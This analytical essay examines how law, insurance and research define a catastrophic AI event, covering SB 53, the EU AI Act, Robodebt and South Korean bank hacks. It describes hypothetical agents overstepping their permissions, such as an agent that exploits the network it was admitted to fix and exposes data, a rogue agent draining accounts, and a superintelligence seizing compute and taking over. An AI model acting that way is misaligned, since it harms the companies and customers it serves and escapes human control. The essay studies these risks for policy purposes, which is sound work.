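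Chubb's wording is closer to Kalinich's distinction. Tom's Hardware reports that the company agreed to cover certain AI incidents but not events that could cause widespread incidents at the same time. The bakery might be covered if its own ordering agent failed and cost it $5 million, but probably not if a fault in a popular model cost the bakery and thousands of other firms $5 million each. The exclusion makes sense for Chubb, which could otherwise face a $10 billion bill. The bakery's loss is just as serious either way, and may be harder to recover from when suppliers and customers are in trouble too.

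Insurers may also struggle to prove that such an exclusion applies. If an agent makes a bad payment, the cause could be a fault in the model or a mistake by the company that set up the agent. Trout and colleagues say it is often impossible to tell which without proper technical logs. A vague division between ordinary and catastrophic losses could therefore lead to a dispute over software records months after the event.

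Companies can buy AI-specific insurance, but the limits are low. Munich Re covers AI model errors up to $50 million, a spokesman told the Wall Street Journal in an article republished by Hindustan Times. According to CSIS, specialist insurers offer a single customer at most $25 million to $50 million. The payroll company in the example therefore already had one of the largest specialist policies available. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said that the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if they could, but that no such cover exists.

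Some of the industry opposes excluding AI from coverage. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told leading insurers that doing so would be a "backward step", and plans to recommend that its clients look elsewhere if an insurer adds an exclusion. Brokers represent the companies that buy insurance, so this is partly a negotiating position. But Reuters reports that most cyber insurers are clarifying how their existing policies apply to AI rather than adding exclusions. QBE, an insurer, calls AI "a risk amplifier, not a fundamentally new cyber risk".

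### Disputes over what an agent did

Cyber policies are usually written for a particular kind of event, such as a hacker gaining unauthorised access. An AI agent can cause a large loss without such an event. In an example from Reuters, a company lets an agent into its network to fix security weaknesses. The agent exploits a weakness on its own initiative, moves through the company's systems and exposes private data. There was no human attacker, and the agent had permission to enter the network. Zhu (2026) similarly argues in *Insurance of Agentic AI* that flawed reasoning and unauthorised decisions can cause significant losses even if nobody has breached the network.

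The victim of a rogue agent often has a better insurance claim than the company that ran the agent. Typical cyber policies cover unauthorised access whether the intruder is a person or a program, according to Stewarts. After an attack like the Hugging Face breach, the victim could ask its cyber insurer to pay for repairs and lost business. The company that ran the agent would have to rely on its liability insurance, which may pay only if somebody shows that the company failed to do something it should have done, rather than just that the agent acted by itself.

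Many policies exclude harm that the insured company caused on purpose, so insurers could also argue that the agent acted deliberately. Stewarts says companies should resist this argument because intent is a state of a human mind. If a policy defines a "user" as an employee or contractor, it might not cover damage by an agent either.

The amount an insurer owes can also depend on how a court counts events. Suppose an agent takes $200,000 from each of 500 customer accounts, $100 million in total. The company's policy has a limit of $50 million per event, and the company must pay the first $250,000 of the loss from each event itself. If a court treats all the thefts as one event, the insurer owes $50 million. If it treats them as 500 events, the insurer owes nothing, because each theft is below $250,000. Billions of dollars depended on a similar question after September 11, when insurers disputed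 whether the attacks on the two towers of the World Trade Center were one event or two.

A company could want to argue that the same harm was one event when it claims on its insurance, but many events when California is deciding whether the harm came from "a single incident" under SB 53.

### Proposals for a government backstop

If private insurers won't cover the largest correlated losses, governments could promise to pay part of them. CSIS proposes a federal backstop that would pay only after officials certified an AI catastrophe and the industry absorbed losses up to a set level. Possible models in US law are the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which covers nuclear accidents, and the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, which helped bring insurers back to terrorism coverage after September 11.

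Under Price-Anderson, payment for a nuclear accident comes from three sources in turn:

1. Ordinary insurers pay roughly the first $500 million.
2. The nuclear industry collectively pays up to roughly another $13 billion.
3. The government covers losses beyond that.

The arrangement has earned the government a modest net income. CSIS warns that copying it for AI would be difficult. The United States has roughly a hundred commercial reactors at known sites, under one federal regulator, and a reactor accident happens in one place. Companies have built AI models into millions of business processes, so officials would first have to work out which of thousands of losses came from the same fault.

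Trout and colleagues suggest that the leading AI developers could also insure one another through a jointly owned company. Each would have a financial reason to make sure the others were careful. Nuclear operators have used such a company successfully, but there are only a few leading AI developers, so a disaster at one could drain the shared fund just as investors and customers abandoned the rest.

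A backstop can also make companies less careful if they expect taxpayers to pay for the worst outcomes. Trout and colleagues describe the US terrorism programme as a plain subsidy and cite evidence that it has had this effect. They argue that a government should attach conditions, such as security requirements or contributions from the companies that benefit. CSIS would pair its backstop with independent checks on how companies manage AI. Either approach would be better than an unconditional promise, because governments tend to rescue important industries after a disaster whether or not they promised to.

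### Is a private loss a public catastrophe?

One objection to this approach is that it presents a private loss as a public catastrophe. Companies often fail. Their shareholders accepted the risk in return for a share of the profits, and other companies usually take over their customers. On this view, the payroll company's $70 million loss is bad luck or bad management, and it is absurd to class it with a pandemic.

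The objection is right about public policy but not about how a company should run itself. Directors who call a $70 million loss catastrophic are deciding when to interrupt someone's holiday, how much insurance to buy and which AI agents to switch off. They aren't asking anyone else to treat the loss as a disaster. The word becomes misleading when a company uses it to seek public money, because the company's ruin is a poor measure of how much everyone else would suffer.

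Some private losses do spread, however. If the payroll company had only $60 million in equity, it would be $10 million short after its insurer had paid. Its creditors, including the customers whose money had gone missing, would bear that shortfall. Its collapse could also leave hospitals unable to pay their nurses on time. If the same fault ruined hundreds of payroll companies in one week, the healthy ones might not be able to take on all the customers of those that failed.

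A government deciding whether to help should therefore consider the total loss across the market, the victims who won't receive compensation and the services that nobody else can provide. Bankruptcy, even of a large company, is neither necessary nor sufficient for a failure to be serious in at least one of these ways.

It is more dangerous to make the opposite mistake and overlook terrible harm to other people because a rich company can absorb the cost. If a developer with $200 billion in equity paid $10 million to each of 100 bereaved families, the cost would be 0.5% of its equity. A risk register that ranked events only by their cost to the company would put those 100 deaths far below the payroll company's mistake. A company therefore needs a separate threshold for harm to others that does not depend on what it can afford.

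Some harms would never appear in the accounts of a company or its insurers. Trout and colleagues observe that insurers have no interest in diffuse harms to society, because nobody can sue over them. For example, if AI-generated lies gradually made voters distrust every election result, companies might never receive a claim.

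## Catastrophe as slow or widespread harm to rights and institutions

A government can wrong hundreds of thousands of people without any one of them losing enough to make the news. Many human rights lawyers and scholars of democracy, and some AI safety researchers, think AI could do its worst damage this way. It could repeat wrongful decisions across a whole population, concentrate power in a few companies or ministries, or gradually leave voters with fewer facts they agree on. *The AI Risk Spectrum* calls these risks systemic and notes that they can arise without any single AI system behaving badly.

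Some definitions of catastrophe cover slow or widespread harm to rights and institutions. The scale that Saeri and colleagues gave their experts has levels for rights, privacy and democratic norms, and *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* counts severe disruption of the global political order as catastrophic, along with millions of deaths. Such harm is hard to call an "event", because it may have no single date.

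### Decisive and accumulative risk

The philosopher Toby Ord treats a catastrophe as "a single decisive event". Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive view. In the usual scenario, developers build a superintelligent system whose goals conflict with human interests. The system seizes computing power, uses it to take over finance, factories and energy, and becomes harder to stop with each gain, until humanity is extinct or permanently crippled.

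Kasirzadeh's alternative, the accumulative view, has no superintelligence in it:

1. Many ordinary AI systems each cause limited harm, such as fraud, job losses or intrusive surveillance.
2. The harm spreads through the institutions most closely connected to each system.
3. Harms from different systems meet and make one another worse.
4. Institutions become less able to correct mistakes and recover from shocks.
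5. A shock that a healthier society would have survived sets off a collapse that nobody can reverse.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake video has ruined public debate, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Hackers then use AI to attack power grids on three continents at once. Markets crash during the blackouts, people who no longer trust any official source riot, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

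The scenario still ends with a sudden event, so a definition based on single incidents would cover the catastrophe, but only its last step, and investigators might blame only the hackers. On Kasirzadeh's account, the earlier damage matters just as much because it turned what would have been a terrible week into a permanent collapse.

One objection is that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that harm can spread fast, but weaker evidence that it would be permanent, since the same connections also helped distribute vaccines. The scenario is a thought experiment, and Kasirzadeh calls for simulations to test the idea.

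### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a path to catastrophe that needs no final shock. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states mostly serve human interests, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work and thought.
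3. If AI replaces that work and thought, people lose both kinds of influence.
4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people did.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, as when a company turns its profits into political influence.
6. People eventually can't command resources or affect decisions, and may be unable even to keep themselves alive.

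The second step is easiest to see in the economy. Workers have received about 60% of US national output for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of that output. Companies need workers, who spend their wages on what companies make. If AI did nearly all the work, much less money would reach ordinary households unless governments redistributed it.

Redistribution would create a new problem by giving governments less reason to listen to their citizens. A government that taxes wages has a reason to keep its citizens productive and cooperative. If it instead taxed AI companies and paid everyone an allowance, that reason would weaken, and the government could threaten to stop the payments. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that live off oil revenue.

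The third step is the most open to dispute. Pensioners do little paid work, yet democratic governments look after them because they vote. A defender of the argument could answer that votes count only while officials, soldiers and police are willing to honour the result. Human soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, but a government with automated forces wouldn't need their cooperation.

During much of this process, output could rise, crime could fall and public services could improve while people lost their say in how any of it worked. The harm would not cross a threshold set in deaths or dollars until very late, if at all.

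These two accounts may underestimate how hard people would resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts include feedback that worsens the harm but none that slows it, and that they show societies moving towards disaster without serious opposition. People act on what they expect as well as on what has happened. A rumour that a bank is failing can ruin a sound bank, and fear of AI could similarly produce mass movements, bans or conflict long before the technology had displaced everyone.

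The criticism is fair but a little overstated. Kasirzadeh's account allows for partial recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and stop the process. They answer that companies profiting from AI would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. Two government scandals offer some evidence on whether resistance would come in time.

### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

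Neither scandal involved a modern AI model. They matter here because they show how software can spread one bad rule across a population.

Australia's Robodebt scheme looked for welfare overpayments. Recipients reported their income every fortnight, while the tax office held yearly totals. The scheme divided the yearly total by 26 and assumed the person had earned that amount every fortnight. If a student earned A$13,000 in six months of work and then claimed benefits for the other six, the scheme would assume she had earned A$500 every fortnight, even when she had earned nothing, and send her a bill unless she could prove it wrong. Officials had used averages before, but automation reportedly raised the number of cases from about 20,000 a year to 20,000 a week.

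The Dutch tax authority treated parents as childcare benefit fraudsters, often over small errors such as a missing signature. It could demand back a whole year's benefit, and many families owed tens of thousands of euros. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score claims for risk. Amnesty International found that the model gave higher scores to people without Dutch nationality, and that the officials who checked the riskiest claims got no explanation of the scores.

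| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2015 to 2019 | About 2005 to 2019 |
| People | About 433,000 | More than 40,000 parents recognised as victims |
| Money | About A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts, of which the government collected about A$751 million | At least €30,000 in compensation per parent, or more than €1.2 billion |
| What the software did | Calculated debts from averaged income | Chose which claims officials would check |
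| What people did | Wrote the rule and kept it despite legal doubts | Stopped payments and demanded the money back |

The average Robodebt demand was about A$4,000 per person, so a regulator who looked at each letter separately would have seen 433,000 minor disputes. The demands totalled more than US$1 billion at the exchange rates of the time, but a law like SB 53 would count that total only if a court accepted all the letters as "a single incident" and the scheme met the law's other conditions.

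A count of deaths would have been no better as a measure. Two mothers told Australia's royal commission that their sons had killed themselves after receiving debt demands. The commission was confident there had been other such tragedies, but nobody knows how many.

The Dutch case also shows how hard it can be to say what the software caused. The model selected parents for checks, but the harsh repayment rule came from officials and judges, and the authority had wronged many families before it had the model. Without the model there would still have been a scandal, though probably with different victims.

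Lawyers, journalists and campaigners in both countries exposed the schemes. Australia's government agreed to repay the money, and the Dutch cabinet resigned in January 2021. This supports Jedlička's view that societies don't simply slide into disaster. But the resistance took about four years to succeed in Australia and well over a decade in the Netherlands, and it relied on human judges, reporters and whistleblowers, the kind of participation that Kulveit and colleagues fear losing.

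### Serious incidents under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act includes harm to rights, as well as to people and property, in its definition of a "serious incident." The definition, in Article 3(49), is nearly the same as the OECD's for a serious AI incident. Both cover death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and serious harm to property or the environment. The main difference is that the Act covers any breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights, while the OECD's definition requires a serious breach.

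Article 73 requires providers of "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and public benefits, to report these incidents to national authorities. The European Commission held a consultation on how to interpret the duty, which closed on November 7, 2025 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). In December the Commission still planned to issue the guidance during 2026, according to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. The duty was due to apply from August 2026, but in July the EU postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duty may therefore not cover many of the systems it was meant for until then.

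The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) would count only breaches that significantly interfere with fundamental rights on a large scale, such as a credit scoring system that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods. Read literally, the Act's wording on rights could make even one unlawful rejection by a hiring program reportable, and the Commission wants to avoid overloading authorities with reports that need no action. But a rejected person usually can't see that individual rejections form a pattern, so someone else has to notice it.

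A Dutch-style risk model that singled out foreign parents would fit the Commission's examples well, but Robodebt would not. *Reporting of Serious Incidents*, an online copy of Article 73, gives the Act's definition of an AI system as one that infers how to produce its outputs, and dividing by 26 involves no inference. The draft also describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance and a malfunction as a failure to perform as intended, whereas Robodebt did what its designers intended. If a modern model were instructed to apply an equally bad rule, its provider could argue that nothing had gone wrong with the system. The Commission's own example of a hiring system that excludes people by ethnicity suggests that this argument might fail, but the wording doesn't rule it out.

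The Act also has a category called "widespread infringement", which providers must report within two days instead of the usual 15. It covers harm to people's collective interests, and the draft gives the functioning of democratic institutions as an example. The harm must reach people in at least two other member states, or the same operator must be causing it in at least three at once. A national tax authority that ruined families only in its own country would meet neither condition, however many it ruined.

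*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) argues that the draft guidance assumes an incident involves one system and occurs once. The paper cites petrol stations in Germany, where pricing algorithms reacted to one another and prices rose without any agreement between the sellers. Each seller could have inspected its own software and found nothing to report. The paper therefore calls for the guidance to include cumulative harm and to let users, researchers and whistleblowers file reports. The second change may matter more, because a broader definition is of little use if the only people required to report can't see the harm.

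### Systemic risk and the code of practice

The AI Act uses a different term, "systemic risk", for the most capable general-purpose models. It means a risk specific to those models' most advanced capabilities that could significantly affect the EU market and spread widely through the products built on them. The Act's explanatory text, quoted in *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*, mentions major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, serious consequences for public health, and harm to democratic processes.

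The EU's code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, helps them decide which risks are systemic. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* lists the characteristics it considers:

- whether the risk is specific to advanced capabilities
- whether its impact is significant
- whether the harm arrives quickly
- whether it compounds or cascades
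- whether it is difficult or impossible to reverse
- whether it is asymmetric, so that a few people could harm many

Gradual disempowerment would score high on compounding and irreversibility but low on speed. The code also names four systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Only manipulation is close to concerns about elections and shared facts. Developers must also consider other risks, including risks to democracy and risks from concentrated power, but they have more discretion over whether to treat these as systemic.

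The reporting deadlines similarly put infrastructure ahead of rights. Developers of these models have two days to report a serious disruption of infrastructure but 15 to report a breach of fundamental rights, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Still, EU law may cover some events that California's does not. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face breach, and *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the breach was reportable, although future incidents may not be.

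### One event or many?

Critics say this definition of catastrophe is too vague to use. Slow harm, such as a decline in trust in the courts over many years, has no clear start that could trigger an emergency plan.

Separating AI from other causes is also difficult. Many voters distrusted election results before chatbots existed, and economic decline or a real scandal can cause distrust too. In the Dutch case, authorities took more than 1,000 children from affected families into care, and many people blamed the benefits scandal. Statistics Netherlands later compared the families with similar ones and found no sign that the scandal had made removal more likely.

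Kasirzadeh considers the objection that accumulated harm is too complex to track, and replies that the complexity is an advantage because it is realistic. This reply isn't enough, because a theory can't be tested if any bad news counts as another step towards collapse.

A regulator could solve part of this problem simply by counting all the harm from one rule or one model as a single incident, much as some insurance policies combine losses with the same cause. The OECD's definition already allows a series of events to count as one incident. Robodebt would be easy to count this way because one agency applied one rule over a definite period. It would have been a very large incident by the end of its first year.

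The rule doesn't help when harm comes from thousands of sources, as with the decline of shared facts. For that, supporters of the accumulative view need indicators that they can follow over many years. Kulveit and colleagues propose several, and appeals against automated decisions would be a useful addition:

| Indicator | Possible sign of accumulating harm | A more innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
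| Workers' share of national income | It falls for years while AI's share rises | A recession, or growth in industries with few workers |
| Share of major company decisions made by AI | It rises, and managers stop overruling the AI | The AI's decisions have improved |
| Share of popular content made by AI | It rises, and people agree on fewer basic facts | People are using AI to polish their own work |
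| Complexity of new laws | Legislators need AI to understand what they pass | The subjects have become more technical |
| Appeals against automated decisions | Courts overturn more of them, and the agency changes nothing | More people know how to appeal |

A rise in one of these would be weak evidence that AI was the cause. The evidence would be stronger if the change was larger in places that had adopted AI earlier. Suppose one province automated its benefits decisions with AI in 2027 and a similar one did so in 2030. If wrongful refusals rose in the first province from 2027 and in the second only from 2030, AI would be the likely cause.

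Even that would show only that AI was doing harm, not that the harm was accumulating. If it were accumulating, each shock would leave institutions weaker, so they would take longer to recover from the next one of similar size. Harm in one area would also be followed by harm in another, as when job losses reduce tax revenue and then the courts' budgets. If trust returned to its old level after every scandal, or if governments corrected each bad system faster than the last, the accumulative view would become less plausible.

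Indicators could also provide the missing trigger. A government could decide in advance that if courts overturned more than, say, 20% of an agency's automated decisions in a year, the agency would have to suspend the system until outsiders had reviewed it. This threshold would be arbitrary, as is a threshold of 50 deaths. Kasirzadeh suggests a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for risks that build up across many banks.

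Nobody yet knows at what level most of these indicators would become dangerous, and Kulveit and colleagues list the tipping points among the questions that need research. The organisation that holds the data may also have reasons to ignore it. In 2017 an Australian tribunal member ruled in several cases that averaged income couldn't prove a Robodebt. The tribunal didn't publish the decisions, and the government didn't appeal but kept sending the letters for more than two years.

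## Which losses count, tested on real events

Whether an event crosses a $1 billion threshold can depend on which losses count. Suppose a frontier model, working without human oversight, attacks the computers of a large port, destroying software and spoiling chilled food and causing $300 million in damage. Exporters whose own goods are undamaged lose another $900 million in sales because ships can't load for two weeks. The port later pays $200 million in fines and settlements. If only property damage counts, the loss is $300 million. If the exporters' lost sales also count, it is $1.2 billion.

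Lawyers call the exporters' $900 million pure economic loss, because it doesn't follow from an injury or from damage to anything they own. Most people would still count it as harm. Adding the fines and settlements would exaggerate the harm, because a settlement compensates people for losses that the other figures already include, and a fine moves money from the port to the government. The port's board would count both anyway, because the port has to pay them, and its insurers would count whatever their policies cover.

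### The word "money" in SB 53

California legislators changed the wording on this point while SB 53 was going through the Assembly. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) describes the bill as it stood in July 2025. The committee analysed the bill again on September 11, and the enacted text on Counsel Stack, a legal research site, matches the September version on the points below.

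| | July 2025 version | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| People killed or seriously injured | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Money | More than $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property" | More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property |
| Which harm counts together | Harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" | Harm from "a single incident" |
| Cyberattacks | The model can conduct one or assist in one | The model conducts one with no meaningful human oversight |
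| Loss of control that a developer must report | Any that causes death, bodily injury, or damage to rights in money or property | Any that causes death or bodily injury |

Lowering the number of people broadened the definition, and the last three changes narrowed the law. The effect of removing "money" is less clear. According to the September analysis, legislators narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. The analysis lists a new exclusion for falls in the value of shares among the changes, but not the removal of "money".

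A court could infer that legislators who deleted the word meant to exclude some financial losses. The exporters' lost sales would be the clearest example, since a sale that never happens isn't property that anyone has lost. Fines and settlements would also be hard to fit into the new wording.

Stolen money probably still counts, because the law covers intangible property and lists theft among its crimes. California's Civil Code and Penal Code both treat money as personal property, although SB 53 doesn't refer to either. Counsel Stack's *California Statutes* (2025) reproduces the exclusion for shares from the law's chapter on whistleblowers. This exclusion also supports a broad reading, because legislators wouldn't have needed it if "property" didn't cover purely financial assets.

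The most natural reading is therefore that losses include stolen money but not money that was never earned. No court appears to have ruled on the question.

The change to the reporting rule may have mattered more in practice. The July version set no minimum for the financial damage from a loss of control, so OpenAI might have had to report the Hugging Face breach because Hugging Face had to pay for the clean-up.

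### One incident or forty

In autumn 2026, attackers broke into dozens of South Korean financial companies, and investigators suspected they had used AI. Segye Ilbo's *금융당국 “정보 유출 총 37개사에서 47만3000건…자금 탈취 10억원 발생* reports that 37 companies notified the regulator of 40 breaches between September 30 and November 3, with about 473,000 records exposed. These breaches could count as one event or 40, depending on the rule for grouping them.

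One possible rule is that the losses must share a cause, such as a single attacker. The authorities found the same internet address in the records of the first seven companies and suspected one person or group, according to The Straits Times' *South Korean banks on high alert after wave of cyberattacks*. But several criminals can rent the same server, so a shared address doesn't prove that there was a single attacker. 도 (2026), in *금융권 해킹사고 16곳·10만건 유출⋯금융위, 보안체계 전면 재점검*, reported on October 14 that the authorities were still investigating whether the breaches were connected. A rule based on cause makes sense, but it may be months before anyone can apply it.

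A time window is much quicker to apply. Reinsurance contracts for storms often treat all the damage within 72 hours as one loss. A 72-hour window starting on September 30 would cover the banks that reported breaches on the next two days, but not the crypto exchange Bithumb, breached on October 12, or the insurer Mirae Asset Life, breached on October 24. It would also never group the losses caused by an attacker who hit one company a week.

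Grouping losses by the AI model involved, as insurers worried about correlated losses might prefer, would work badly for the Korean bank hacks. Investigators reportedly found traces of ARTEX, a Chinese-language program that looks for weaknesses in computer systems and plans ways in. According to The Korea Times' *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (2026), it can connect to models from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Anthropic. Grouping by model could therefore split the losses caused by one attacker or combine those caused by attackers who had never met. An insurer measuring its exposure to one model would still want to group the losses this way, but a prosecutor would not.

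The July version of SB 53 would have suited a campaign like this better, because "scheme, or course of conduct" plainly covers a series of attacks by one person. Under the enacted law, a lawyer would have to argue that five weeks of break-ins were "a single incident". The thefts in South Korea were far too small for this to matter, but whether a larger campaign counts could depend on that argument.

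### A person, a vendor and a model

SB 53 also requires the developer's activity with its model to "materially contribute" to the harm, without defining "materially". Suppose investigators confirm that the attacker used ARTEX with a frontier model. One party chose the targets and started the program, another wrote it, and a third trained the model. The companies' defences were also weak. At Shinhan Bank, the attacker got past identity checks on a mobile service for loan brokers, according to Sports Chosun's *Shinhan Bank chief Jung Sang-hyuk, who championed “internal controls,” faces grilling* (2026). Mint's *South Korea bank hacks* describes the service as a third-party system, separate from the bank's core payment network. An emergency check of 555 financial companies found that 130 needed to improve their security. Problems included missing updates and unsupported software.

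A simple test of causation is whether the harm would have happened without the model. Lim Jong-in, a professor of information security at Korea University, told The Korea Times that human hackers would need weeks, if not months, to plan and carry out attacks on this scale. If he is right, the model may have made little difference to the breach at Shinhan, which a skilled person could perhaps have managed alone, but a large difference to how many companies were breached. Whether the model caused the harm then depends on whether the breaches count as one incident or forty separate incidents.

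California courts use a looser test in negligence cases. A jury decides whether somebody's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, meaning more than a remote or trivial one, and several causes can each be substantial. A court might read "materially contribute" in the same way. Under that reading, a model that found the opening at Shinhan and worked out how to use it would probably have materially contributed, however careless the bank had been, while a model that only translated the attacker's notes probably would not have.

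Human oversight would be harder to settle. The Straits Times reports that ARTEX chooses its next method of attack from the results of the last one, so the attacker may have done little more than enter a list of banks. Under the July version, the model's ability to assist would have been enough. Under the enacted law, the answer depends on whether entering a list and watching the results is "meaningful" oversight. If the model fell below the law's computing threshold, the attack would not count regardless of oversight.

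All of this assumes that AI was involved. A South Korean official told the news agency AFP that the use of ARTEX was "highly likely", but Mint notes that the authorities have not established that AI carried out the attacks.

It is also hard to prove that the leak caused the losses people suffer later. Han Chang-min, a South Korean lawmaker, pointed out that Shinhan's customers would struggle to show that a later fraud came from this leak. A criminal who phones a customer could have got the number in many other ways. The country's financial regulator supports a bill that would avoid some of these disputes by making financial companies repay part of what people lose to phone scams, whether or not the company was at fault. A regulator adding up the harm from an attack would still have to guess how many of the frauds to include.

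### Four events under five definitions

Three other events are useful for comparison. Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost a large sum in 2012 when its trading software malfunctioned. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case.

Neither Knight's software nor CrowdStrike's update was AI, so a definition of a catastrophic AI event would exclude both. To test the rest of each definition, the table treats both events as if an AI system had made the same mistake.

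| Event | Reported loss | Harm to civilisation | SB 53 | Loss of control | Loss to a company or its insurers | Harm to rights and institutions | Deciding word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | More than $460 million | No | No | No | Yes, for Knight | No | "Absorb" |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | About $5.4 billion for the largest US companies | No | No | No | Yes, by Verisk's threshold | No | "Property" |
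| Anthropic settlement, 2025 | $1.5 billion | No | No | No | No | An incident, but not a catastrophe | "Doing" |
| South Korean attacks, 2026 | At least $745,000 stolen and about 473,000 records exposed | No | No | Not on current evidence | No | An incident if AI was involved, but not a catastrophe | "Loss" |

All five definitions exclude the Anthropic settlement and the South Korean attacks. Only the definition that insurers and company risk managers use includes Knight and CrowdStrike, but neither involved AI. So, strictly speaking, none of the four is a catastrophic AI event under any definition.

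Two of the losses exceeded $1 billion, but SB 53 would exclude both regardless of size, because neither a faulty update nor a company's decision to download books is a crime, a cyberattack or an escape from human control.

### Knight Capital and the word "absorb"

On August 1, 2012, Knight was using new trading software on only seven of eight servers because a technician had failed to install it on the eighth. Old code on that server began sending unintended orders. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight made more than four million trades in about 45 minutes. It first announced a loss of $440 million, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission later put the figure at over $460 million. The uncertainty is small because Knight had a record of every trade.

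For those 45 minutes, Knight's staff were not in control. In one attempted repair, they made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working. But the problem ended when they disconnected the system, and the loss was well below the $1.4 billion threshold that Stix and colleagues use for loss of control.

Knight qualifies under the fourth definition because it couldn't absorb the loss. It needed $400 million from outside investors within days and merged with a competitor the following year. If a large bank had lost the same amount, it could have absorbed the loss, and no definition in the table would have covered the event.

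### CrowdStrike and the word "property"

A CrowdStrike update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers on July 19, 2024, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand. These losses count as a single event under every grouping rule, because they had the same cause, involved the same software and happened on the same morning.

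Parametrix, which monitors cloud services for insurers, estimated that the outage cost the Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion in direct losses. It expected cyber insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of that, or $540 million to $1.08 billion. These modelled estimates leave out small businesses and companies based outside the United States, so the worldwide loss was probably larger. Even $540 million in insured losses is more than twice Verisk's $250 million threshold for a cyber catastrophe, although insurers could absorb a loss of that size.

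If a frontier model had crashed the same computers in an unsupervised cyberattack, the case under SB 53 would depend on the meaning of "property". Much of the cost came from cancelled business and extra work, and most of the computers were usable again after a repair. Lawyers would argue over whether a computer that won't start for two days is "damaged". The July wording might have helped the case for counting refunds, since an airline that refunds a ticket gives up money it already held, but it would have helped less with tickets the airline never sold.

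The faulty update was the undisputed shared cause of the outage, but Delta Air Lines and CrowdStrike disagreed about how much of Delta's loss each had caused. Delta said the outage cost it about $500 million and sued CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike blamed Delta's own systems and response, pointing out that other airlines had recovered sooner. If CrowdStrike was right, part of Delta's loss counts toward the cost of the outage but not toward the loss the faulty update caused by itself.

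### The Anthropic settlement and the word "doing"

Authors sued Anthropic for downloading pirated copies of their books. In June 2025 a federal judge found that training AI models on the books was fair use, but that this didn't excuse building a library from pirated copies. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books.

The size of the payment is certain, but it is a poor measure of the harm. Buying one copy of each book at $20 would have cost about $10 million. US copyright law lets courts award up to $150,000 for each work that somebody wilfully copies, even without proof that the owner lost any money. Anthropic therefore paid largely to avoid the risk of a much bigger award.

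Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement falls outside SB 53, even though copyright is intangible property. The writers still own their copyrights, and the law covers only harm from an incident involving a frontier model "doing" one of the listed things. People at Anthropic, not a model, obtained the books. The OECD's definition of an AI incident is broader on this point, because it includes harm from the development of an AI system and counts violations of intellectual property rights.

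The settlement doesn't meet the fourth definition either, because Anthropic could pay it from its own funds.

### The South Korean attacks and the word "loss"

The size of the South Korean event depends heavily on what counts as a loss. The Korea Times' *Over 470,000 pieces of personal data leaked from 37 financial firms* (2026) gives the regulator's estimate of the theft as about 1 billion won ($745,000), less than a thousandth of SB 53's threshold. Jung's *E9pay reportedly loses 2.5 billion won across 90 cyberattacks* reports that one money-transfer company alone may have lost about $1.9 million. That is more than the regulator's total for the whole financial sector, so the total can't include all of the company's loss. Together, the two figures come to about $2.6 million.

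Customers withdrew far more money from the banks than was stolen. Demand deposits at the five largest fell by more than 20 trillion won, or about $15 billion, in 11 days, according to The Korea Times' *Banks race to ramp up AI defenses as deposits fall after cyberattacks* (2026). If withdrawals counted as losses, the attacks' cost would be about 20,000 times the regulator's estimate and well over the $1 billion mark. On Saeri and colleagues' scale, $15 billion would fall in the gap between "severe" and "catastrophic".

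But customers who withdraw their savings still have them. Deposits fell by only 3%, and some customers may have been paying bills or buying shares. A withdrawal becomes a loss only if the bank has to sell assets cheaply or borrow at a high interest rate to pay its customers, and nobody has reported that.

Even the thefts leave some doubt about who lost the money. Segye Ilbo reports that the attackers took it partly from accounts in which small companies pooled their customers' funds, but that no individual customer had yet lost anything. The companies would bear the loss if they made up the shortfall, but customers might bear it if their company went bankrupt first.

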